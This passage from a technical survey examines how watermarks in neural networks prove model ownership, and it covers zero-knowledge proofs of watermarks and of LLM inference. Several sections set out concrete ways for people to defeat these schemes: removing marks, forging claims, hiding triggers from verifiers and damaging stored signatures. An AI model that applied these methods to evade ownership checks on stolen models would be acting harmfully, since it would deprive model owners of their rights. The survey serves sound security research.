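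3. They fine-tune the model on both sets, with an extra term in the loss that pushes the output layer away from its original weights.

The random labels disrupt the regions near ordinary images where triggers are likely to lie, even though the attacker never learns the trigger pattern. On CIFAR-10, with 5% of the data, the attack cut the success rates of existing watermarks by at least 88.79% and kept accuracy within 1.15% of the original. It cut one entangled watermark's success rate by 91.25%, while the model's accuracy dropped by 0.54%. None of eight older removal methods removed every watermark in the comparison.

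Nobody could train an equally accurate classifier from scratch on 5% of CIFAR-10, so these watermarks do not have the persistence that Theorem 1 requires. The result does not apply directly to the abstract images of Adi and colleagues, which are not altered copies of ordinary pictures. Xiao and colleagues use a similar idea in their own more robust watermark, for which they collect varied images from outside the model's task and train the model to classify them all as one additional class. This watermark kept a success rate of at least 70.15% after an attacker copied the model through queries and then applied the new removal attack to the copy.

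They also remark that the ideal way to remove an entangled watermark would be to make the model unlearn the watermark data, which attackers usually cannot do because they lack that data. However, a verifier who has run the test has the watermark data.

Weight watermarks are also vulnerable to neural structural obfuscation, a 2023 attack in which a copier makes the watermark unreadable without changing the model's behaviour. Suppose a neuron feeds its output to the next layer with a weight of 0.6. The copier can replace it with three identical neurons whose outgoing weights are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the next layer receives the same total. They can also add neurons with outgoing weights of zero, or pairs whose contributions cancel, and then reorder and rescale the neurons. A detector that looks for the marked weights in fixed positions then reads the wrong ones.

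Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, showed how to reverse this obfuscation. Their program feeds test inputs to the model and looks for neurons that contribute nothing or whose outputs are always proportional to one another. It merges them and adjusts every later layer that uses them. If the old outputs y and the merged outputs y′ satisfy y = My′, replacing a later layer's weights W with WM leaves that layer's output unchanged. Jiang and colleagues report 100% recovery on modern image networks, even when the attacker combined several kinds of dummy neuron.

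Recovery does not require the watermark key or the original model, so anyone could run it before a public check. However, the evidence is limited to convolutional networks, and the program does not carry its corrections through attention layers, which language models use throughout.

### Adding a second watermark

A pirate who can add their own watermark and claim the model does not need to remove the owner's. Adi and colleagues simulated this attack by training a second trigger set into a watermarked model for as many epochs as the owner had used. When they then fine-tuned the model, the original watermark survived better than the added one. If this were generally true, a judge could fine-tune a disputed model and see whose triggers survived.

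In *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Wenger and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the scheme for four tasks. In their attack, the pirate had 5,000 of the original training images and trained for ten epochs, or one for the face-recognition model. Each pair of figures gives the values before and after the attack.

| Task | Ordinary accuracy | Owner's triggers | Pirate's triggers after attack |
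|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.5% → 97.4% | 100% → 48.8% | 93% |
| Faces (YouTube Faces) | 98.4% → 95.4% | 99.8% → 53.3% | 98% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 96.0% → 95.7% | 100% → 98.0% | 98% |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 84.7% → 84.0% | 100% → 98.2% | 98% |

The pirate successfully embedded a watermark in every case, and for digits and faces this also removed about half of the owner's watermark. Li and colleagues then reproduced the original procedure, training both watermarks equally and then fine-tuning for ten epochs, and got the opposite of the earlier result. Averaged over digits, objects and traffic signs, 82% ± 3% of the pirate's watermark answers remained, compared with 57% ± 2% of the owner's.

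The difference may come from the networks. The CIFAR-10 model of Li and colleagues was about nine percentage points less accurate than that of Adi and colleagues, and a network's size and training schedule can affect how long it retains arbitrary labels. Neither experiment isolates the cause. But if the order can reverse between two careful attempts at the same test, a judge should not use durability to decide who came first.

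The result also depends on the detection threshold. After the fine-tuning, a verifier who requires 90% of the triggers to match would reject both claims, while one who requires 50% would accept both. Accepting them would be statistically justified, because an unrelated ten-class model would match 57 of 100 random labels with probability below one in a billion billion. The two watermarks are then equally genuine, and only dated commitments can show which was there first.

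*Hashed Watermark as a Filter* proposes another way to settle such disputes. The owner can submit to the judge a copy of the model that contains only the owner's watermark. A pirate who merely added a watermark cannot do the same, because all of the pirate's copies contain both. This works as long as the pirate cannot erase the original watermark, but the results for digits and faces suggest that adding a second watermark sometimes erases much of the first.

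### When the attacker has the triggers

None of these attackers had the owner's key. Li and colleagues say that a small amount of training would corrupt a leaked watermark, and the piracy tests indicate roughly how much training that would take.

To relabel the owner's triggers, the holder trains the model much as a pirate does to add new ones. In the tests above, the pirates' training took 5,000 images and at most ten epochs, and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.3 to 3 percentage points. The pirates taught their models over 90% of a new trigger set, whereas the holder needs to change only just over 10% of the owner's answers to make the model fail a 90% threshold.

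The estimate is indirect, since replacing a memorised answer may take more training than learning a new one. But on the digit and face models, the pirate's training displaced about half of the owner's answers without targeting them. A holder who trains directly on the owner's triggers should therefore need fewer than ten epochs.

### What a holder can do with the queries

The holder can evade a black-box check without retraining the model if they can recognise or dilute the verifier's queries. Hitaj and Mancini's *Have You Stolen My Model?* (2018) tested both approaches against the scheme of Adi and colleagues.

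The holder runs several stolen models side by side and returns the majority vote. Ordinary inputs get good answers because all the models are accurate. On one owner's trigger, only that owner's model has learned the label, and the others answer more or less at random. With seven digit classifiers, each with ten triggers of its own, owners could confirm at most 25.5% of their triggers on average. With three classifiers, the figure was 34%. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Hitaj and Mancini put the figure at about 15% with seven models, because the models' answers to a trigger nearly always differ and the service then picks one at random.

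The holder of the stolen network trains a detector to recognise triggers. Hitaj and Mancini used the network itself to turn images into lists of features, then trained a small classifier to separate photographs from abstract images. Each epoch took less than two seconds on an ordinary laptop. Detectors built on five well-known ImageNet networks were between 92.97% and 95.81% accurate. When a query looks like a trigger, the service returns a random class, because the owner might notice a refusal. Some ordinary images also look suspicious and receive random answers. If the detector misclassifies triggers and ordinary images at the same rate, between 4% and 7% of genuine queries are affected.

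These attacks defeat a verifier who requires a 90% match, but a lower threshold would often still reveal the copy. An unrelated model with 1,000 classes matches, on average, 0.1 of 100 random labels. Fifteen matches would happen by chance less than once in a trillion trillion tests. Even if a detector let only five triggers through, all five would match by chance less than once in ten million tests. The digit experiment gave the owner much weaker evidence because it used only ten triggers and ten classes, so one match is expected by chance.

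The detector also needs to know roughly what triggers look like. *ComMark* (2025) tested two general methods for spotting unusual inputs that don't rely on examples of triggers. On traffic signs, they caught 0% to 29% of the triggers from seven watermarking schemes, and none of the abstract images. They also flagged 13% to 15% of ordinary inputs, so for most schemes they were more likely to block a genuine customer than a verifier.

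Repeated public checks remove this protection because the first check gives the holder real triggers. The holder can then block those exact images or train a detector on them, and lowering the threshold does not help if no trigger reaches the model.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ZeroMark*, avoid sending triggers altogether. Their method tests for watermarks in datasets, where the owner adds a secret pattern to some training images and gives them a target label, so that any model trained on the data learns to react to the pattern. They found that such a model also shows traces of the pattern in its answers to other images. The owner tests for them as follows:

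1. Starting from ordinary images, the owner searches for the closest points at which the model's answer switches to or from a given label.
2. At each such point the owner adds many small random disturbances and records which ones change the answer. Averaging the disturbances according to the answers gives an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which the model moves fastest towards that label.
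3. The owner computes the cosine between each gradient and the secret pattern, subtracts the average cosine for random patterns, and keeps the largest values.
4. A statistical test compares these values for the target label with those for the other labels.

On CIFAR-10, the largest cosines averaged 0.102 for the target label and 0.028 for the others when the pattern was a small square. The averages were 0.368 and 0.030 when the pattern was blended into the whole image. In tests with four kinds of watermark and two datasets, models trained on the marked data gave p-values of 10⁻¹² or less, while innocent models gave 0.74 or more. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the watermark were absent. One check on CIFAR-10 took about 30 minutes.

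The queries reveal little about the pattern. For the small square on CIFAR-10, a measure of the information that queries share with watermarked images was 18.1, compared with 64.3 for ordinary triggers and close to the 15.9 for images with no watermark. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they have only experimental evidence for this and cannot prove that a holder is unable to recover the pattern. The holder also has the model, so they can compute the same gradients exactly instead of estimating them from answers.

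The method hides the secret from the holder but not from the verifier. The third step requires the pattern, so in public verification an outsider must either receive the pattern or trust the owner's calculation.

### False claims against models that nobody copied

A dishonest owner can claim a model without changing it. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* tested an attack in which the cheat picks a random bit string, then keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts a matrix until it extracts that string from them. Against the scheme of Uchida and colleagues, the forged key passed with 100% of its bits correct on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. As with a secret direction, the cheat could also have built the matrix from the model's own weights, reversing their signs for each 0 in the string.

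A commitment dated before the model's release prevents this, because the cheat has to know the weights. It is less effective for trigger sets, because a cheat can commit in advance to inputs that most networks label alike. These inputs can be adversarial examples instead of abstract images. A cheat could design them on their own models, and independently trained networks often make the same mistakes on them. The ownership claim would then be false even though the commitment's date is genuine.

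Verifiers can make this harder by not letting claimants choose the labels. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* computes each label from the trigger image and a secret key with a keyed hash. A cheat can still discard every image whose computed label is inconvenient, keeping about one in ten if there are ten classes. Computing all the labels from a hash of the complete trigger set would prevent this selection, because replacing one image would change every label.

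### Signatures derived from the owner's key

A leaked watermark also creates a risk of impersonation, because anyone who learns an ordinary trigger set or bit string can present it as their own. Digital signatures address this risk by linking the watermark to a private signing key. Public verification requires the watermark to remain in the model after outsiders have seen how to read it. A signature does not ensure this, although some designers present signatures as a solution to public verification.

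Li and colleagues derive the watermark from a signature. The owner signs a message containing their identity and the time, and hash functions turn the signature into a small black-and-white block, its position in the image and a label. For most tasks the block measures six by six pixels. Instead of ordinary black and white, its pixels take the values −2000 and 2000, while normal pixels lie between 0 and 1. The owner trains the model on two rules:

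- If someone stamps the block on an image, the model must still give the correct answer.
- If someone stamps the inverted block, with black and white exchanged, the model must give the watermark's label.

The first rule ties the watermark to ordinary accuracy, and the owner can introduce it only when first training the model. Pirates made 500 attempts per task to add their own patterns, training for ten epochs each time (one for faces). Ordinary accuracy fell from 87–99% to 11–36%, and the pirates' watermarks reached only 5–28% accuracy. On the digit model, a pirate with all the training data needed about ten times as much computing as training from scratch. The owner's watermark lowered ordinary accuracy by an average of 0.6 percentage points over six tasks, although the CIFAR-10 model lost 2.0 points.

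To check a claim, the verifier tests the signature with the owner's public key, derives the block from it and requires both rules to hold at least 80% of the time. Li and colleagues argue that a forger would have to break the signature scheme or reverse the hash, but their patterns are too small to fully support this argument. On CIFAR-10, a six-by-six block has 2³⁶ possible designs, 26 × 26 positions and ten labels, which gives about 2⁴⁹ combinations. A forger who has learned the pattern can keep signing new messages with their own key and should expect to produce it after about 460 trillion signatures. This would take a lot of computation, but far less than the 2⁸⁰ standard. A ten-by-ten block would meet that standard, and Li and colleagues' measurements suggest that it would not noticeably reduce accuracy.

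Removal is the larger problem, because the verifier learns from the signature exactly where the block goes and what it contains. The model has to satisfy both rules, so an attacker only has to break one. The second rule is an ordinary backdoor, which the attacker can target by training the model to give correct answers when the inverted block is present. Li and colleagues accept this risk and therefore distinguish private verification by a trusted authority from public verification. For public verification, they suggest embedding several signed watermarks at the start and keeping some in reserve. They report that their models could hold several without losing accuracy. Each public check uses up one watermark, as with the multiple trigger sets of Adi and colleagues.

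### A signature stored in the model

PK-Judge, a scheme from 2025, stores the signature itself in the network. One wrong bit would invalidate the signature, so the owner adds redundant data that lets a decoder correct errors. The watermark has 768 bits, 512 for the signature and 256 for error correction. The owner then uses an existing watermarking method to write these bits into the network, for example into the average activity of one layer on a secret set of inputs.

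To make a claim, the owner gives a judge the information needed to extract the watermark. The judge extracts and repairs the signature, checks it with the owner's public key and sends the owner a new random message to sign. Someone who has only copied an old signature cannot sign this message.

In tests on image classifiers, including ResNet-18, ResNet-101 and DenseNet-201, the decoder recovered the signature without error. The signature also survived up to 200 epochs of fine-tuning, the deletion of 90% or more of the weights, and attempts to overwrite it with a second watermark. In the overwriting tests, the attacker knew which layers carried the watermark but not the secret inputs or the projection matrix, both of which the judge receives during a check.

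Error correction offers little protection against an attacker who can choose which bits to flip. The code works on bytes, and its 32 redundant bytes can repair at most 16 damaged ones. Flipping one bit in each of 17 bytes therefore makes the signature unreadable. Those 17 bits are 2.2% of the watermark, whereas an ordinary 256-bit string with a 10% tolerance fails only after 26 flips, or about 10% of its bits.

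PK-Judge argues that the check leaks nothing useful, because an old signature does not help anyone sign a new message. This is correct for impersonation, but someone who wants to keep using a stolen model does not need to impersonate the owner. They need the judge to find no valid signature, and they can damage the stored one without a signing key. The challenge does not rule out piracy either, since a pirate who adds their own signature can answer a challenge under their own public key.

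### Choosing the weights with a hash

In *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, the same hash supplies the watermark's bits and determines which weights carry them. The owner hashes the key, a random matrix, to get 256 bits, repeats these bits along the list of weights in a layer, and keeps only the weights that line up with a 1. After four such rounds, about one weight in sixteen remains. The owner averages these in groups and embeds the 256 bits much as Uchida and colleagues did, with the key matrix as the secret matrix.

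Tying the location to the hash prevents a simple fraud. If claimants could choose the location freely, a cheat could pick any key, compute its 256 bits and then search the model for weights whose signs match. Here a new key changes both the bits and the location, so the cheat cannot keep one fixed while changing the other. The verifier accepts a match of at least 88.29%, which allows 29 wrong bits and gives each forged key a chance below 2⁻¹²⁸ of passing.

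The filter also makes overwriting harder. Someone with a different key selects different weights, and after four rounds the two selections should share only about a sixteenth of their weights. In the experiments, the attacker took ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-100 and retrained them on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs while writing in a new watermark. The table compares the filter with the scheme of Uchida and colleagues.

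| Attack | Uchida and colleagues: accuracy | Uchida and colleagues: owner's bits | Hash filter: accuracy | Hash filter: owner's bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New watermark at normal strength | 93.30% | 100% | 93.65% | 100% |
| 100 times the strength | 92.95% | 94.53% | 93.53% | 100% |
| 1,000 times the strength | 92.89% | 53.90% | 93.09% | 100% |
| Normal strength, 10 times the learning rate | 91.79% | 62.10% | 91.58% | 92.18% |
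| Normal strength, 100 times the learning rate | 79.68% | 47.26% | 75.20% | 50.78% |

When the second watermark was embedded at 1,000 times the normal strength, the share of the older watermark's bits that still matched fell close to the 50% expected by chance, while the model's accuracy barely changed. The hashed watermark failed only when the attack had also ruined the model. On this task, fine-tuning without a second watermark preserved 85.93% of the older watermark's bits, below the 88.29% threshold, and 100% of the hashed watermark's bits.

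The forgery test is less informative because it used only ten random forgeries against the hash filter, whereas the attack on the older scheme adjusted the matrix step by step. The random forgeries matched about half of the bits, as any random guess would. The argument that the filter also resists cleverer forgeries depends on the properties of the hash function.

All these attackers could see which layer carried the watermark but did not have the key, and the threat model assumes a fully trusted verifier. The verifier needs the key matrix, and anyone who has that matrix can hash it to find every marked weight. An attacker with the key can therefore write a different string into exactly the same weights, because the filter no longer keeps the attacker's changes away from the owner's bits.

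### A signature checker beside the network

The signature checker in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* runs alongside the network without changing its weights. When an input arrives with a valid signature, the checker replaces the network's answer with the watermark's label. The experiments used ResNet-18, with 100 handwritten digits as triggers. With valid signatures, the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet versions both gave the watermark's label for every trigger. Without them, the CIFAR-10 version did so for 14% of triggers and the ImageNet version for none. Ordinary accuracy stayed at 92.26% for CIFAR-10 and 80.11% for ImageNet because the network had not changed.

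Fine-tuning the network cannot weaken this watermark, but the proof of persistence covers only changes to the network and assumes that the checker stays in place. A thief who has the model file can see the checker and delete it without any triggers or training data. The thief could also train a new network without the checker on the model's ordinary answers, a limitation that *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* acknowledges.

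The design therefore suits an owner who runs the model on their own server and never releases the file. A thief who offers the model through their own service controls everything that reaches it. The auditor has to send a signature with every trigger, and the signatures in these tests are 2,420 bytes long, so the thief can discard the signature and pass on only the image.

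## Zero-knowledge proofs: what the prototypes prove and what they cost

A digital signature shows who is making a claim, but the verifier still has to learn where the watermark is to read it. With a zero-knowledge proof, the owner runs the detector privately and proves to the verifier that the detector accepted. Cryptographers have known since the 1980s that such proofs exist for practically any computation. Their usefulness for watermarks depends on the computing resources they require and exactly which statement they prove.

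### Proving a weighted sum

Adelsbach and Sadeghi (2001), in *Zero-Knowledge Watermark Detection and Proof of Ownership*, worked out such a proof for a standard image watermark. The owner slightly changes the k strongest frequency components of a picture according to a secret sequence W₁, …, Wₖ. If D₁, …, Dₖ are the components of the picture under test, the detector computes

corr = (D₁W₁ + … + DₖWₖ) / √(D₁² + … + Dₖ²)

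and accepts if this is at least a threshold δ.

The protocol uses commitments that allow arithmetic on their contents. To commit to a number m, the owner computes gᵐhʳ mod n, where g, h and n are public and r is random. Multiplying two of these commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their contents, and raising one to the power d multiplies its content by d. A verifier who has the picture and the commitments to W can therefore compute

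com(A) = com(W₁)^D₁ · com(W₂)^D₂ · … · com(Wₖ)^Dₖ

which is a commitment to the weighted sum A = D₁W₁ + … + DₖWₖ. This is why a linear detector suits the method. Its main calculation only multiplies secret numbers by public ones and adds the results, so the verifier can do it without the owner's help and without seeing W.

Division and square roots are awkward to prove, so Adelsbach and Sadeghi square both sides and test whether

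C = A² − B ≥ 0, where B = δ² · (D₁² + … + Dₖ²)

The verifier can compute B. The owner commits to A², proves in zero knowledge that the committed value is the square of A, and then proves that C is not negative without revealing C.

The same protocol works on published weights. It needs whole numbers, so the four toy weights used earlier are multiplied by ten to give (3, 1, 2, −2). With the secret row (1, 1, 1, 1), the verifier gets a commitment to A = 4 but cannot see the value. If δ² is 0.5, then B = 0.5 × 18 = 9 and C = 16 − 9 = 7, so the owner can complete the proof. But squaring A discards its sign, so a strongly negative correlation would also pass. This doubles the chance of a false positive unless the owner also proves that A is not negative.

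The watermark's owner can prove the absence of a watermark by showing that C is negative. A falsely accused developer might want such a proof, but only the owner can produce it.

### ZKROWNN: a proof for small networks

A trigger-based watermark is harder to prove, because the secret inputs pass through the network's layers before the detector sees a result. Sheybani, Ghodsi and colleagues (2023), in *ZKROWNN*, built a complete system for this case. They used DeepSigns, an existing watermark that stores a bit string in the average activity of one layer on secret trigger images. The owner makes the proof, with these inputs:

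- public: the suspect model and the highest bit error rate that counts as a match;
- secret: the trigger images, a projection matrix, the bit string and the choice of layer.

The proof shows that the owner knows secret inputs for which the following procedure accepts the public model:

1. Run the trigger images through the network as far as the marked layer.
2. Average the layer's outputs.
3. Multiply the averages by the projection matrix, which gives one sum per bit.
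4. Apply the sigmoid function 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) to each sum, and read a 1 if the result is at least 0.5 and a 0 otherwise.
5. Compare these bits with the owner's string and accept if the error rate is low enough.

To prove this, Sheybani and colleagues rewrite the procedure as an arithmetic circuit, a long list of equations, called constraints, that use only addition and multiplication of whole numbers. The network's weighted sums fit this form once the owner scales up the decimals and drops the remaining digits. The sigmoid contains an exponential, so they replace it with a polynomial of degree nine. For comparisons, such as the test against 0.5, the circuit usually has to split a number into bits, and the equation b(1 − b) = 0 forces each bit b to be 0 or 1. The circuit can then count a mismatch between two bits b and b′ as b + b′ − 2bb′, which is 0 if they agree and 1 if they differ.

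The sigmoid could have been left out, since it reaches 0.5 exactly when the sum reaches zero. In separate benchmarks on 128 values, proving the sigmoid took 8.4 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for a simple threshold.

The proof system, Groth16, needs a setup for every new circuit, which produces a proving key for the owner and a verification key for everyone else. The setup uses secret random numbers that would let anyone who kept them forge proofs, so the owner must not run it alone. Sheybani and colleagues assign it to a trusted third party or to the verifier. If one verifier runs it, everyone else who relies on the result has to trust that verifier.

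After the setup, the owner generates the proof and publishes it as a single message. Anyone with the verification key and the suspect model can check it later without anyone else, including the holder, taking part. Sheybani and colleagues tested two small image classifiers, each with a 32-bit watermark in its first hidden layer, on a desktop computer.

| | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Objects (CIFAR-10) |
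|---|---|---|
| Type of network | Fully connected | Convolutional |
| Weights in the marked layer | 401,408 | 864 |
| Constraints | 2,093,648 | 590,624 |
| Setup time | 68.4 s | 32.4 s |
| Proving key | 280 MB | 117 MB |
| Proving time | 45.1 s | 11.2 s |
| Proof size | 127 bytes | 127 bytes |
| Verification key | 16 MB | 35 KB |
| Verification time | 29.4 ms | 1 ms |

Verification takes very little computation. Proving takes longer, but the circuits stop at the marked layer, which is the first in each network, so the proving times cover only that layer. The sizes of the verification keys are consistent with this, at about 40 bytes per first-layer weight in both cases. A watermark in a deeper layer would take longer to prove. Anyone who inspects the circuit can also see where it ends, which makes the choice of layer hard to keep secret.

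The number of trigger images must also have been small. The circuit for digits has about five constraints per first-layer weight, which is enough for only a handful of images if each weight needs roughly one constraint per image. DeepSigns uses about 1% of the training data as triggers, or 600 images for MNIST. A proof for all 600 might take around a hundred times as much computation.

Memory limits also led Sheybani and colleagues to calculate a small part of the digit network's first layer outside the circuit and enter the results as secret inputs. This keeps the triggers hidden, but the proof does not check those calculations, so a dishonest owner could enter false results.

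A 32-bit string is also short. An unrelated model has about a one in four billion chance of matching all 32 random bits, or one in 780,000 if the verifier allows up to three errors. The proof confirms that the bits match but does not make an accidental match less likely.

### FedZKP: proving knowledge of a solution

Yang, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *FedZKP*, avoid proving anything about the network. Their scheme, like that of Bakr and colleagues, is for federated learning, where several clients train one model together. Each client picks a random matrix A of 0s and 1s, a secret string s and a string e with a fixed number of 1s, and publishes A and

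y = A·s ⊕ e

where ⊕ is addition without carrying, so that 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. Without e, anyone could find s by solving ordinary linear equations. With a known number of wrong answers in unknown places, the problem is widely believed to be very hard. The server hashes all the clients' matrices and y strings together, and the clients embed the hash in the model's weights in much the same way as Uchida and colleagues embedded their bits.

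To check a claim, the verifier reads the bits from the suspect model and compares them with the hash of the published values. The client then proves knowledge of s and e. In each round, the client masks them with fresh random values and commits to three results, and the verifier asks to see two of the three. Any two look random. A cheater can prepare for at most two of the three possible requests, so their chance of passing a round is at most 2/3. The chance of passing 300 rounds is about 10⁻⁵³, and 137 rounds would meet the 2⁻⁸⁰ standard.

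With matrices of 600 rows, 300 rounds took 2.2 seconds for the client and 17.9 seconds for the verifier. These times do not depend on the network's size, because the proof does not involve the network. Unlike in ZKROWNN, the client has to be online for every new verifier.

False ownership claims are also harder to make under FedZKP than under ZKROWNN. Because the embedding matrix is a public standard, a false claimant cannot adjust it to fit someone else's model. They would have to find published values whose hash nearly matches the bits already in that model.

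But the proof hides only the solution to the puzzle. The position of the watermark, the embedding matrix and the hash are all public, and an attacker needs nothing else to change the bits. To test such an attack, Yang, Gu and colleagues added random noise to the marked weights. On a ResNet-18 with 2,048 bits, detection failed only after accuracy had dropped from 94.1% to 78.6%. However, an attacker who knows the matrix would instead move the weights along its rows, which flips the same bits with a much smaller change.

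Such an attacker could also overwrite the original hash with the hash of their own puzzle and then give a valid proof that they know the solution. The security theorem excludes this case by assuming that attackers damage no more bits than the check tolerates.

### Secret detectors for images and text

Two further tests involve watermarks in generated content. *Provable Watermark Extraction*, a 2025 workshop paper by Bagad, Domb and colleagues, presents a proof system called zkDL++ and applies it to Stable Signature, Meta's watermark for generated images. The watermark's extractor is a neural network with nine convolutional layers, and Meta has to keep it private to prevent attacks. The input is public and the network is secret, the reverse of ZKROWNN.

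Someone free to choose the extractor's weights could build an extractor that finds any desired message in any image. Bagad and colleagues therefore have the owner publish a commitment to the weights together with the watermarking system, and they include the commitment in the statement to be proved. One proof for an image of 128 × 128 pixels took 5.4 minutes on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. They had not yet tried to use the card efficiently.

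*PVMark* covers text watermarks, whose detectors are much simpler. In the best-known kind, a secret key and the preceding token (a word or part of a word) divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens. The marked language model picks green tokens more often than chance. To test a text of n tokens, the detector counts its green tokens, G, and computes

z = (G − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

where γ is the green share of the vocabulary. The owner has to prove only that G is correct, since anyone can calculate the rest. For each token, the circuit hashes the secret key with the token and its predecessor, compares the result with a threshold and adds one to the count if the token is green.

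The original scheme shuffles the vocabulary at every position, which takes a lot of computation to prove. *PVMark* replaces the shuffling with a hash function designed for arithmetic circuits and proves the repeated steps by folding, a technique that merges many identical checks into one. Setup and proving together took about 16 seconds for 200 tokens and about 30 seconds for 2,000. For SynthID-Text, a more complicated text watermark, they took about 32 and 175 seconds for the same lengths. Proofs for 200 tokens were about 10 KB. The owner has to mark the text with the adapted scheme from the start, so the method does not help with watermarks already in circulation.

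A weight watermark would take similarly little computation to prove, because its detector does not run the network. The 256-bit example from Uchida and colleagues requires 147,456 multiplications. ZKROWNN proved about 46,000 constraints per second on the digit network. At that rate, proving the multiplications would take three or four seconds, however large the rest of the network is. Checking the committed matrix would take additional time.

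### Costs for large language models

For a trigger set, the owner has to prove the network's forward pass, the calculation that turns an input into an answer. The fastest recent progress on this comes from research on a different problem, which is that customers of an online service cannot tell whether the provider ran the model they paid for or, as *NANOZK* points out, a cheaper one. The provider could show which model it ran by attaching a proof to each answer.

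In late 2025, zero-knowledge proofs of inference looked impractical for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for LLaMA-2-7B (seven billion parameters). It also cites zkLLM, which took 986 seconds to compute commitments for a 13-billion-parameter version and 803 seconds to prove one forward pass. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) still described such proofs as infeasible for large models. As late as September, *Beyond Training* (2026) rated them as a research project blocked by overhead.

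By then, proving was already getting faster. In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) proved whole generated answers at 86 tokens per minute for Gemma 3 and 174 for the older GPT-2, or up to 1,855 with the work spread over several machines. In August the company Attestable reported 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* objects that the company did not name its proof system, so outsiders could not assess its security.

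Anthropic released FlashProve as open source in November. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that the prototype generates proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, at 110 tokens per second on a single H100 graphics processor. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times.

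| System | Model | Reported proving speed |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2, 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds per forward pass, plus 986 for commitments |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 86 tokens per minute |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens per second |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 110 tokens per second |

The table shows a trend, not exact ratios, because the systems ran on different hardware and a forward pass can cover many tokens at once. Verification is fast in all of them. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 2.36 seconds for zkLLM on the seven-billion-parameter model, with a 183 KB proof, and Gailly and colleagues report 1 to 3.7 seconds.

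Suppose a watermark check uses 44 triggers of 120 tokens each, including the answer. The owner then has to prove 5,280 tokens, which would take roughly an hour at DeepProve's speed for Gemma 3 and about 48 seconds at FlashProve's. These systems prove that a provider's secret weights produced an answer the customer can see, whereas an owner would need to hide the triggers and answers and also prove the comparison with the committed labels. The forward pass should still account for most of the proving time, but none of these results comes from a watermark check.

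Deleting some of a network's connections speeds up proving but is unsuitable for ownership disputes. *TeleSparse* (2025) used this method to cut proving time by 46% and the prover's memory use by 67%, but it lowered accuracy by about 1%. A provider can do this to its own model before committing to it. An owner who did it to a suspect model would be proving something about a different model, and the deletions might also damage the watermark.

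### Fixing the key before the dispute

ZKROWNN assumes that the owner follows the protocol, and its circuit does not require an earlier commitment to the key. Without that commitment, a valid proof is very weak evidence of ownership, because suitable keys exist for every network. A cheat can build the projection matrix from the average activity of a model they did not watermark, just as they could build a matrix for the scheme of Uchida and colleagues from the model's weights. The cheat then knows a key that the detector accepts, so their proof will pass verification even if the proof system is perfect.

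The owner must therefore prove that the key they used is the one they committed to before the suspect model appeared. The circuit can check the commitment by hashing the secret inputs and comparing the result with a published value. The commitment's date has to come from a bulletin board or registry that the verifier trusts, because the circuit cannot check it.

*PVMark* has the owner commit to the key before marking, but its published proof procedure for the simpler text watermarks omits the commitment from the public inputs. An implementation has to include it and check that the key matches. Without that check, a dishonest prover could try random keys until one worked. This wouldn't take long, because with a quarter of the vocabulary green and a threshold of z = 4, about one random key in 16,000 would flag a given 200-token text as watermarked.

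Even after an early commitment, the hidden triggers may be inputs that most networks label alike, and cut-and-choose does not reliably catch these. But the circuit can enforce that all the labels come from a hash of the complete trigger set, without revealing any images. *PVMark* shows that some hash functions take little computation to prove.

Adelsbach and Sadeghi solve the problem with a registration centre. It checks that a work is new, generates the watermark itself, embeds it and signs a certificate that contains the commitments. The owner can later prove ownership to anyone without involving the centre. The certificate also contains a commitment to the unmarked original, and the proof compares the disputed work with that original. Without this comparison, an owner could embed a registered watermark in someone else's picture and claim to own that picture too.

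A dishonest owner who knows both the watermark and the original could still construct a work that passes the test. Adelsbach and Sadeghi expect such a work to look random or badly damaged, and suggest further proofs that the work is within a set distance of the original. A similar centre for neural networks would have to choose the key before training and, if an unmarked model exists, keep it for comparison.

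### Connecting the proof to the suspect model

A proof applies to the model in its public input, so the verifier must check that this is the disputed model. If the disputed model's file is published, the verifier can round its weights to whole numbers in the same way and compare them with those in the input. ZKROWNN's tests covered only the first layer, so a match there would not show that the rest of the network was also copied.

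Proofs for text watermarks leave more unproven. The public input in *PVMark* is a piece of text, and a valid proof shows that the text carries the owner's watermark, but not who produced it. A dishonest owner could generate a passage with their own model, attribute it to a competitor and produce a valid proof of the watermark.

If the suspect model is available only through an online service, the holder has the weights and the owner has the triggers, so neither can make the proof alone. *zkComposer* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the server with the secret weights makes the proof, so the holder has to cooperate. The holder might also commit to an innocent model for the check and serve customers the stolen one. In *NanoZK* (2026), the verifier checks the weight commitment against the model's announced identity, but the proof cannot show that the announcement was honest.

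Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a provider that commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. If the holder gave every customer proofs for the same commitment, it could not switch models for the check. It also could not filter out triggers or take a majority vote among several stolen models, unless it had made these steps part of the committed system. The owner could then send the triggers as an ordinary customer, although the holder would still see them. But a thief has no reason to install such a system voluntarily, so a court, regulator or marketplace would have to require it.

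### What the watermark has to supply

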